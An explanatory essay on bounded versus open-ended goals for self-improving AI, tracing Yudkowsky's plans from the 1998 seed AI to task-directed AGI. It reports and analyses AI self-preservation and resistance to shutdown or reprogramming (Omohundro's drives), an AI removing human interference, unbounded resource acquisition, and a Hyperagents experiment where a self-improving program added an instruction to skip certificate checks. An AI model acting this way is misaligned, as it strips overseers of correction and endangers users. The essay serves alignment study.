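# Bounded and open-ended goals for self-improving AI

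## What makes a goal bounded or open-ended

A self-improving AI changes its own program or training, or builds its successors, to become more capable. No system yet does this entirely without human help, but since at least 1998 people who expect one have disagreed about what goal it should have. Some want an open-ended goal, such as finding the meaning of life or understanding the universe. A system can always make more progress on an open-ended goal, so no state of the world completes it. Others want a bounded goal, which limits what counts as success, where or when the goal applies, or how much effort the system spends. The disagreement appears in research plans, mathematical designs and programs that people have run, and it rests on a few ideas about goals in general.

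### Goals, utility and self-improvement

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Its final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. When someone catches a bus to see a friend, the visit is the final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one. If the friend turns up at the door, there is no longer a reason to catch the bus. Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses a rough behavioural test, under which a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals.

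A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a diner gives curry 10, soup 6 and salad 0. One café has curry on half of all days and only salad on the rest, while another has soup every day. The diner can't tell in advance what the first café will have, so it makes sense to compare the cafés by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. This is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for the first café and 6 for the second. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, here going to the second café. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, so with a threshold of 4 it would accept either café.

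Much of the theory about advanced AI assumes maximisers. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, gave the usual reason. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws in itself until it behaved like a maximiser. That may go too far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. And as Armstrong notes, many designs have no separate utility function (neural networks don't, and neither do humans). The maximiser is an idealisation, but it is useful here because it shows how an agent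 would act on a goal if nothing else in the agent moderated the goal's effect.

The closest everyday analogy to self-improvement is a toolmaker who uses a lathe to make a better lathe, then uses that one to make a still better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. In the late 1990s, "seed AI" was the name for the first program in such a chain, which would be less capable than humans but meant to improve itself far past them. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, found little consensus on whether the chain would speed up or peter out. One argument they list against it speeding up is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

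### Four kinds of limit

A goal can be bounded by four different limits: a ceiling on utility, a restricted part of the world, a deadline and a cap on effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI do what people intend, uses the word "task" only for goals with similar limits, which an agent can fully satisfy while working in a limited region, for a limited time and with limited effort. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits.

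Take a robot whose job is to map a cave. The same job looks quite different under each limit.

| Limit | The goal | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on utility | Produce a map that shows every passage a person can walk through. Such a map scores 1, anything less scores 0, and nothing scores higher. | How long the robot works and how much it uses up |
| Restricted part of the world | Make the map of this cave as accurate as possible. No other cave counts. | Accuracy, which can go from metres to millimetres and beyond |
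| Deadline | Map as much cave as possible, anywhere, by noon on Friday. | How much the robot takes over before Friday, and what it leaves running afterwards |
| Cap on effort | Map as much cave as possible with one robot and ten kilowatt-hours of electricity, then stop. | Which caves, and how good a map can get |
| None | Map as much cave as possible, in as much detail as possible, for ever, by any means. | Everything |

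The ceiling, the region and the deadline limit how good a result can get, where it counts and when. Only the cap on effort limits what the agent does to get that result, and a goal can have the other three limits without it. Arbital illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story. The broomstick's goal is to have one particular cauldron at least 90% full before 1 pm, and no outcome scores more than 1. A maximiser with this goal still keeps pouring, because each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full enough.

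The broomstick's deadline limits its goal to events before 1 pm, so the goal gives it no reason to avoid wrecking the workshop at 1:05. Discounting the future doesn't replace a deadline. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts at a constant rate, so that a resource counts for less the later it arrives. The discount shrinks the present cost of launching a space probe in 100 million years along with the present value of whatever the probe would collect, so the agent has no reason to plan a date to stop gathering resources.

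Limiting a goal to one region restricts where success counts, but the agent can still act elsewhere. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to work out better arrangements for the planet or to defend it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this point into a small mathematical model. Their universe consists of n separate regions, and the agent's utility is a sum with one term for the final state of each region:

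U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to a region when that region's term in its utility function stays the same whatever happens there. The region may still hold resources that make more actions possible. Suppose a series of actions there permanently uses up no resources and produces extra ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and give the example of building solar panels, which produce more energy than went into them. If the agent's existing plan leaves enough spare resources to start, the agent can add the cheap lunch and the plan will score at least as well as before. If the extra resources also make a better action possible elsewhere, the agent can do strictly better. A cave mapper with no interest in the village above the cave therefore has a reason to strip the village of copper, if the copper is useful and nothing in the utility function favours leaving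 it there.

The model is deliberately simple. Its agent always finds the best plan, and one region affects another only through the agent's resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is not entirely realistic. The model does establish that an agent's indifference to a region doesn't protect that region.

To cap effort, *The advantage of not being open-ended* recommends giving a computer a finite budget of some resource, such as time, along with completion criteria that it can always check. The cap has to apply to every part of the system. Arbital warns that an agent with a properly limited goal might still contain a sub-program that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as it can, and that part would then have an open-ended goal even if the whole does not.

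### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If it is right, people can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that a goal is foolish and drop it. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be very good at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay as its only final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to install.

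The thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong concedes. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong defends a narrower version that excludes such cases. He argues that anyone who rejects it must make the strong claim that, for some goal, a human society with a million years, huge resources and every motivation to succeed could not build an effective machine that pursued it.

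*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic because the two evolved together in living things, where what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair reason to doubt that intelligence and values will be fully separate in every machine, but a weaker reason to think they can't be, since engineers don't have to follow evolution's route. Someone choosing a goal therefore can't assume that a very capable system will care about human welfare, or about any other particular thing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that successful training does not guarantee this.

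Final goals may vary almost without limit, but the means to them overlap, as Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*. Even a chess-playing robot, if capable enough, would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources. Omohundro defined such "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

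Bostrom restated this as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are surviving, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, and getting better technology and more resources. These apply to the cave robot, which can't finish the map if someone scraps it or reprograms it to dig for gold. Better software, better sensors and more batteries would help it find the way.

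People disagree about how strong and how general these tendencies are, and Bostrom's own version has exceptions. Intelligence has drawbacks, and an agent may want less of it. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it settles permanently on a rock. An agent may also have reason to change its final goals, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because one of its goals is to become the kind of agent that values compassion. Most relevant to the choice between bounded and open-ended goals is Bostrom's special case for self-improvement, in which an agent would value greater intelligence very highly if its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. An agent that needs only a usable map of one cave has much less to gain from becoming more intelligent.

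### What self-improvement changes

People still choose the goals. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In engineering, humans supplied the goal but no longer needed to supply the method. Full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help, had not been achieved.

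*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a self-improving system's successor will inherit its objective and preferences. Omohundro's argument gives the system a reason to ensure this, since even a subtle change to its goal would, by the standards of its present goal, spoil everything it does from then on. A system that reasons this way will practise goal preservation, keeping the same final goals through each round of improvement. This is welcome if the goal is good, but any mistake in the goal passes to successors that are far more capable and have the same reason to keep it.

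Correction also gets harder for the people involved. Conitzer discusses a plan in which an AI takes over keeping its successors in line with human interests, and observes that once people step back, the initial system either is aligned with humanity or is not. People could instead insist on approving each step, but judges already tend to defer when fairly simple software labels a defendant high-risk. Conitzer expects it to be even harder for people to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one.

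In small experiments, faults have already passed from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a program that modifies both a working agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. Some of the test tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for, so the program added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tests. The instruction was hardly a final goal, and a person who knew where to look could have deleted it.

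Models that start out safe can also become less safe over repeated rounds of training on their own outputs, as Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. Small risks add up over many rounds. If each of 100 rounds had an independent 1% chance of altering the goal, the original goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

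Even a goal that survives may be the wrong one. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) lists ways a machine could botch an order to paint all cars pink. It might paint everything pink to avoid missing anything that could count as a car, or paint the cars white because white paint is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. Yudkowsky also asks that the machine improve itself no further than the paint job requires, but somebody has to specify that limit correctly too.

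People who favour bounded goals worry that a system with an open-ended goal will never finish pursuing it, however capable the system becomes. Those who favour open-ended goals worry that a narrow goal may be wrong or incomplete, or that a system able to rewrite itself will abandon it.

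## The 1998 plan for an AI that would look for the meaning of life

*Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) described a seed AI with no fixed final goal. Yudkowsky, still in his teens, announced the work half-finished on an email discussion list that September. The AI would start from the possibility that some goal is objectively worth pursuing, regardless of what anyone wants, and would then make itself intelligent enough to find out what that goal was. Yudkowsky called this arrangement an interim goal system. It was nearly the opposite of what he asked for eighteen years later, a car-painting machine that improves itself no further than the job requires.

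One part of the document was titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", after the rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. The directive was to keep arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals out of the AI. Another list member, Damien Broderick, objected that no limited mortal can know in advance which goals a different intelligence would regard as arbitrary. In *Re: AI Prime Directive* (1998), Yudkowsky answered that the rule might be unachievable, but that nobody should break it on purpose. Michael Lorrey then suggested giving the AI one rule, to follow its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky rejected that too, saying that the AI should have no basic rules at all, not even to serve the truth.

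### From no goal to a first goal

Writing to Bostrom in *Re: FAQ Additions* (1999), Yudkowsky argued that a machine without a goal could still have a reason to act. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. The AI doesn't know how likely the first possibility is, but only the first could give it a reason to choose one action over another, because all choices are equally good if every goal has a value of zero. The AI can therefore act as if some goal has value without having to believe that one does.

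Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that some goal has value, and it can either work on becoming more intelligent or shut down. If some goal has value, working is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2. If nothing has value, both are worth 0.

Work: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1

Shut down: 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.02

Working has the higher expected value. At a 50% chance, the expected values are 5 for working and 1 for the alternative, and at one in a million they are 0.00001 and 0.000002. For any chance p, the difference is 10p − 2p = 8p, which is positive whenever p is above zero, so the AI can rank its options without estimating p. The argument doesn't depend on the zero either. Yudkowsky (2008) later pointed out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that it works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, because it requires only a tie.

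The arithmetic is correct, but the 10 and the 2 need a separate justification. An AI that doesn't know which goal has value needs some other reason to think that working on its intelligence is better than shutting down. Yudkowsky's reason was that some rules of thumb apply to any goal. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so thinking about the unknown goal is worthwhile even before anyone knows what it is. Bostrom later called a similar idea instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky used his version constructively, reasoning that if most goals require the same means, an AI can start on the means before it knows the goal.

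Finding the answer before acting is also better than guessing. Suppose the AI has narrowed what it ought to do to two equally likely possibilities, filling the galaxy with music or keeping it silent. A guess scores 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, which averages 0. Finding out first scores 10 either way. This holds only if the search does no damage. An AI that uses up something irreplaceable, such as human beings, in order to grow may learn too late that this was what had value.

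### Finding a real goal, or none

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to eventually learn of a goal with real value, so that it no longer had to suppose one, and to act on that "external" goal instead of its interim goals. He didn't claim to know what the goal would be, though he thought the felt experience of pleasure was the most plausible candidate. Human survival would depend partly on whether the superintelligence still needed atoms for anything and whether it considered humans valuable. If it needed atoms and didn't value humans, they would die. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, but the arguments changed from month to month, and he concluded that he had no idea what the answers were.

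The search could also end with the AI becoming certain that nothing has value. In the example above, p would be exactly zero and both options would score 0. *Singularity Analysis* gives this a moderate probability and predicts that the interim goal system would collapse and the AI would become inactive. Yudkowsky didn't worry about it, since a world without value already made no difference to which option scored higher.

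In December 1998 a list member who used the name Samael asked what would stop an AI from deciding that life was pointless and turning itself off. "Absolutely nothing," Yudkowsky replied, and he counted this as a safety feature. If the programmers made a mistake in the interim reasoning, he argued, the reasoning would most likely collapse and the AI would shut down, which engineers would call a fail-safe design.

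That is too optimistic. If all actions tie, the AI has no more reason to shut down than to carry on, so whether it shuts down depends on what its program does by default. A mistake could also replace a right preference with a wrong one rather than wipe out every preference, and the AI would then keep running and act on the wrong one. Dan Clemmensen (1998), another member of the list, added that an AI turning itself off would stop nothing unless every AI did the same, because a single AI could still choose to extend itself.

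### Why not install a goal?

Bostrom suggested building in respect for human rights as a fundamental value and letting the AI revise its values once it was intelligent enough to do so safely. The AI could still discover an objective morality if there was one. Yudkowsky expected trouble well before the AI reached that level of intelligence. If programmers told an AI to make humans happy, it would also learn that its programmers wanted humans to be happy. From that fact it would work out its own version of the goal, almost certainly with slightly different priorities, and the two versions would conflict. He preferred to explain to the AI why something mattered, so that the goal would follow from what the AI knew.

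*Singularity Analysis* claims more broadly that installed goals won't last. If an AI redesigns itself many times, a goal it has no reasons for only has to fade out once to be lost for good, but the AI can work out a goal again if it has reasons for it. Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, reasoned goals would be certain to prevail over installed ones.

*Comparative AI disasters* (1999) turns this into a thought experiment about two AIs, one of Bostrom's design and one of Yudkowsky's. Bostrom's has an initial goal of maximising joy, with the space for a justification left empty. Yudkowsky's has interim reasoning that links pleasure to what is good. Each then discovers that a "goal" is only an inefficient way of storing decisions so as not to work them out afresh, and replaces its whole goal system. Yudkowsky's AI restates its chain of reasoning in the new system,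 or shuts down if it failed to think ahead. Bostrom's may take the unexplained goal for a leftover of the old design and drop it. (Yudkowsky admitted that if either designer had done the job properly, the AI would have asked for advice before touching its goals.)

The story ends this way because it assumes that an AI keeps only what it can justify. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation implies that an agent that wants as much joy as possible would keep that goal when it redesigned itself, even if it couldn't justify it. In 1998 Yudkowsky treated a final goal as a kind of belief, which a cleverer mind would check and perhaps reject, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a cleverer mind need not do this. Yudkowsky's engineering point is better: a program that rewrites itself can lose things by accident, and a goal stored in only one place is easier to lose than one that the rest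 of the system can reconstruct.

### Billy Brown's program that stops

The most direct alternative on the list came from a programmer, Billy Brown (1998), in *Singularity: AI Morality*. Brown asked why anyone should build a seed AI in the first place, and proposed three changes to Yudkowsky's design:

1. The AI gets a single arbitrary top-level goal and stops running when it has achieved that goal.
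2. It has no full self-awareness. Its modules can exchange information, but none of them has the job of thinking about thought.
3. It can write and modify other programs, but it can't rewrite itself while it is running.

The result would be a powerful tool. It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but Brown thought people could build it much sooner and use it to enhance human abilities before any AI could take over the world.

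This goal is bounded in one respect, because the work has an end point, but nothing in the list limits what the program does before then. Brown also expected the tool to help write better AIs, and one of those might not stop even if the original program did.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that these features were too central to useful intelligence to leave out. Hard problems break down into smaller ones, so even a program with one goal may need a full system of subgoals. A program with such a system would need only a fairly small blind search to start finding interim goals of its own. The AI might also reach its decisions through chains of predictions that bypass whatever the programmers labelled as goals, so the goal system they wrote may not be the one that steers it.

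He had a similar doubt about self-awareness. If one module can think about a second, and the second about the first, something is already thinking about itself. He worried that programmers might code self-awareness without realising it. Under the ban on self-enhancement, he imagined the AI redesigning pieces of its own code without knowing what they were, while a human put the changes in place. He doubted that such an AI could document its work well enough for the human to understand it.

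Yudkowsky saw a trade-off between usefulness and predictability. Anyone who removes a feature must find another way to do what it did. His example was Eurisko, an earlier program that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best. He said it would "collapse in a heap" if it couldn't watch and improve itself.

The strongest of these replies is that programmers can't be sure a simple top-level goal is what drives the AI. In the Hyperagents experiment, a standing instruction to skip certificate checks shaped what later versions did, although nobody had set it as a goal. But the same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's own plan, because programmers can't be sure that an elaborate chain of interim reasoning drives the AI either.

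Brown replied the next day with a more detailed order of work. The first product would be a limited code-writing program, which could earn enough money to pay for further research. After that, people would choose each improvement, tell the AI to write it, and add the code themselves. Anthropic described its engineering in 2026 in a similar way, with humans supplying the goal and Claude writing most of the code. Brown didn't think his arrangement could last forever, because sooner or later someone would make a sentient version by accident, but he thought it might delay that by a decade or so.

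Neither man thought lasting constraints were possible on a system that rewrites itself. Brown had said so in his first message, and Yudkowsky was delighted to have "finally found someone sane". Two days later Brown told Bostrom and others that a fixed morality module would eventually break, or the AI would get round it, while a module that changed along with the AI would mutate unpredictably. He thought the best anyone could do was teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that they required it to be nice to fellow sentient beings. Brown's single goal was therefore only for a program that couldn't rewrite itself, and he had nothing firmer to offer for a true seed AI than Yudkowsky did.

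### Value for some and not for others

The argument for interim goals allows for only two possibilities, objective value or no value. Dan Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out a third, that something may have value to one agent and not to another. This possibility doesn't cancel out of the argument. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, the result might be good for the AI and bad for Fabulich, and if value is relative, both judgments would be correct. Fabulich would then be right to oppose building the AI.

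In the earlier example, Fabulich chooses between supporting the AI and opposing it, and there is a 1% chance that value is objective, in which case supporting it is worth 10 and opposing it is worth 2. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that value is relative and the AI would take him apart if people built it. In that case, the outcome is worth −50 to him if they build it and 0 if they don't. In the remaining 98%, nothing has value.

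Support: 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) = −0.4

Oppose: 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.02

The ranking has reversed, and it now depends on the probabilities. The original argument seemed to avoid that dependence. With these figures, Fabulich would oppose the project if the chance of the third case were above 0.16%.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the section on interim goals was out of date. The system no longer assumed anything about whether value was objective. The AI assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" after that phrase if he liked. This assumption would let the AI make decisions, but it gave Fabulich no reason to want the AI built, because his complaint was that the most correct option for the AI might be a disaster for him.

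Another gap is that ranking actions by expected objective value gives an agent a reason to choose the highest-ranked one only if the agent already cares about objective value. A paperclip maximiser could follow every step of the derivation, agree that some goal may well be objectively valuable, and go on making paperclips.

Yudkowsky denied that an AI needed any such concern at the start. In *Re: Posthuman mind control* (1999), he argued that an AI's choices are consequences of its knowledge and rules of thumb, and that a separate set of goals is just one way of connecting choices to a mind. Even if he is right that the program needs no component labelled "goal", a programmer who makes an AI pick whichever option is most likely to be correct has built in a preference for correct options. By Armstrong's behavioural test, a machine that ends up looking for objective value from many different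 starting points has that search as a goal. The goal is also open-ended, because the plan does not limit how intelligent the AI may become or what it may use up. Judged by the Prime Directive, this goal looks as arbitrary as joy or human rights.

A blank-slate AI wouldn't know how to search, either. Yudkowsky later acknowledged in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) that someone who knows nothing about morality has no reason to expect one way of looking for it to work rather than another.

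### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky did not think there was time to settle such questions first. He told Brown that his main reason for building a seed AI was to beat the nanotechnologists, who hoped to make machines that could assemble things atom by atom. If nuclear war didn't destroy humanity in 2000, he expected "grey goo" to do so a few years later. Grey goo is a runaway mass of tiny machines that turn everything they touch into copies of themselves.

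*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out a schedule in response to this fear. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. The target was 2010, and preferably 2005, his guess at the deadline for reaching it before more destructive technologies arrived. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI in the open, and companies would use early versions to find bugs and cut the cost of writing software. A nonprofit institute would pay for the final stage. The early steps resemble Brown's, with a programming tool helping to fund later work, but Yudkowsky meant to continue until the system could improve itself past human ability and decide what to do next.

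Brown had never found grey goo plausible. He thought even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky would trust an AI over any human, including himself, while Brown trusted no single being with unlimited power and thought humanity's chances were better with a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another. Neither a seed AI nor grey goo had appeared by 2010.

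Even a real deadline wouldn't have settled the choice of goal. Brown claimed that his tool would be quicker to build, so a deadline favoured the seed AI only if Yudkowsky was right that the tool wouldn't work. Rushing to build the AI also makes sense only if it is less dangerous than the threat behind the deadline. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms, and asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication to the project hardly changed as the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

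The cancelling argument doesn't justify that indifference, because it removes only the case in which nothing has value. It leaves the case in which human lives have value and the AI destroys them anyway, and the more likely that case is, the stronger the reason to wait or to build something else. By September 2000, in *Re: Goals*, Yudkowsky had come to think that programmers could give the AI default goals in case life turned out to have no meaning.

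## How Yudkowsky moved from open-ended goals to limited tasks

Yudkowsky changed his plan several times, beginning with the default goals of September 2000. Over the next fifteen years, he moved from an AI that discovers its own goal to one that works out what humanity wants, and then to one that does a single job and stops. By 2025 he was calling for a worldwide halt to AI development before anyone could build any of these systems.

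### A fallback in case life has no meaning

Brian Atkins funded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), one of several blog posts about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky recalls realising that Atkins would probably rather not die even if life were meaningless. The 1998 argument had set aside the case where nothing has objective value, because all options would then be equal. But if people have preferences even in that case, they have a reason to oppose the AI and support a project that respects their wishes. Fabulich had described a similar conflict in 1999. The default goals were supposed to end that conflict by giving the AI something to fall back on.

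Yudkowsky had already made the same change to his own goals, adopting one plan in case morality is objective and another in case it is subjective. This gave him some confidence that the AI wouldn't discard the second plan either, though one person's experience is weak evidence about a program that rewrites its own code.

The new plan gave people no way to stop the AI. Samantha Atkins, a member of the email list, warned that any intelligent system may rebel if it sees that its controllers are blocking its goals. Yudkowsky agreed that a friendly AI would remove human interference, but not the humans themselves, because harming them would defeat its own goal. He expected it to invent nanotechnology and so become independent of people.

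In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that this halfway position had both helped him and held him back. With a fallback in place, he could admit a 10% chance that his old view was wrong, then 20%, without giving up the project. But he never rethought the rest of the plan, and he still meant to start writing the AI as soon as the institute had enough money.

### Friendliness as the top goal

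In June 2001, the fallback grew into a nearly book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and don't harm them, from the point where they can make real-world plans to any higher level of intelligence. In this design, friendliness is the AI's top goal, and the AI values its own improvement only as a means to it. One of Yudkowsky's short summaries of friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which an AI could pursue for as long as there were people.

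Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such measures might work well for a while, but he expected them to fail completely in the long run.

He also considered a story a sceptic might tell, in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and it kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers. The task is narrow and has an end, but the AI's effort has no limit. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who hears the story recognises the result as unfriendly. If an AI fully understood how people make that judgment, its designers might not need to compromise on what it could do. But the AI would also have to act on the judgment, because an AI whose only goal was the proof could know exactly why people objected and still carry on.

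### The mistake in the first plan

Yudkowsky dates his real break with the early plan to late 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), it came out of a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that produces a particular outcome without any thought. He already had two other examples, human intelligence and natural selection, of processes that steer the future into a small part of what is possible. The story gave him a third, and he saw that all three belonged to a general type, which he called an optimisation process. An AI of this type steers towards whatever its utility function ranks highest, and it has no separate faculty for checking whether that is worth having.

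He then asked what his old design would have done. If it had been coherent enough to do anything, it would have filled all the space it could reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The AI was supposed to gather the means to any goal while it looked for the real one, so if it never found the real one, it would keep gathering.

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected the AI to become inactive if it became certain that nothing has value. But a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain, just as Arbital's broomstick is never completely certain that the cauldron is full. By the 1998 argument, any chance above zero that something has value is enough to keep the AI working.

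The early plan also relied on the belief that a sufficiently clever mind will recognise the right goal and adopt it. Yudkowsky attacked this belief in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). Suppose a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. The second mind would hear the same argument and not accept it. Yudkowsky adds that stripping a mind of all its assumptions doesn't help, because without them it can't reason any more than a rock can.

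This establishes only that, for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. It doesn't establish how common such minds are or how likely an engineer would be to build one. Still, the early plan depended on whichever AI somebody happened to build agreeing, and Yudkowsky had given no good reason to expect that it would.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop and admit he didn't yet know how to build a friendly AI. He had once argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking, but he now thought he could argue that only because he knew too little to see the consequences. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited probably wouldn't be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in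 building powerful AI faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is a sound rule for the team itself, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building one.

### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004) next proposed a more ambitious goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

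The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This isn't a majority vote, since a weak and muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave the options open. (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of the detailed rules within two days, and left both versions in the paper.)

Yudkowsky made the change because he thought programmers may be wrong about morality and have no more right than anyone else to settle it for the whole species. Suppose human values have 245 components and the programmers install only ten. Even if they install those ten perfectly, the AI will disregard the other 235, and it might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Under the new plan, the programmers supply only a method for finding out what people would want. If people would want a different method, or no AI at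 all, the AI replaces itself or shuts down.

Yudkowsky had realised by then that a self-modifying maximiser with a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, so he looked for a goal that could change and still survive self-improvement. His proposal gave the AI a way to correct its own goal. Early in its development, the AI would call a programmer or shut down if people's wishes were too confused to extrapolate. Otherwise, it would make corrections by predicting what people would object to. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Living people would have no separate veto if the prediction was wrong.

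Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* calls carrying out humanity's extrapolated volition an "autonomous open-ended mission". What people would want can cover the rest of history, and no state of the world completes the mission. It would end only if the extrapolation favoured ending it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it. But he thought he had no right to program that ending into the AI, because it was only his own idea of a good future.

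The method is also very hard to specify. To explain how a small group with strong feelings could protect something it cares about, Arbital had pointed to a bargaining model of Bostrom's. If the bargaining fails in that model, each party has a random chance of becoming dictator. A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting what this allows. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell −100 and nothing at all 0, a random dictator is worth this much to the other 99%:

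0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the 99% would be better off giving up the entire future in exchange for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to carry out the plan.

### One limited task at a time

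By about 2015, Yudkowsky and others writing for Arbital had come to see extrapolated volition as a goal for a second AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes what the first should be. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can handle most kinds of mental work, and a task-directed one follows a series of human orders, each with a bounded goal. Bostrom calls such an AI a genie, and one that pursues long-term goals on its own a sovereign.

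A genie's designers have less to specify than a sovereign's, and so less to get wrong. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is hard, but it may be easier than describing everything people value. The genie can ask its users about unclear cases before and during the work. It also needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Even so, Arbital suggests only that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

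In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected limits on intelligence because they would fail as the AI improved. Such limits make more sense for an AI that never needs to improve that far. Arbital's *Limited AGI* links them to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An agent that built a helper with slightly wrong goals would probably want to limit the helper's powers, and a corrigible AI would see why its own makers want to limit its powers too.

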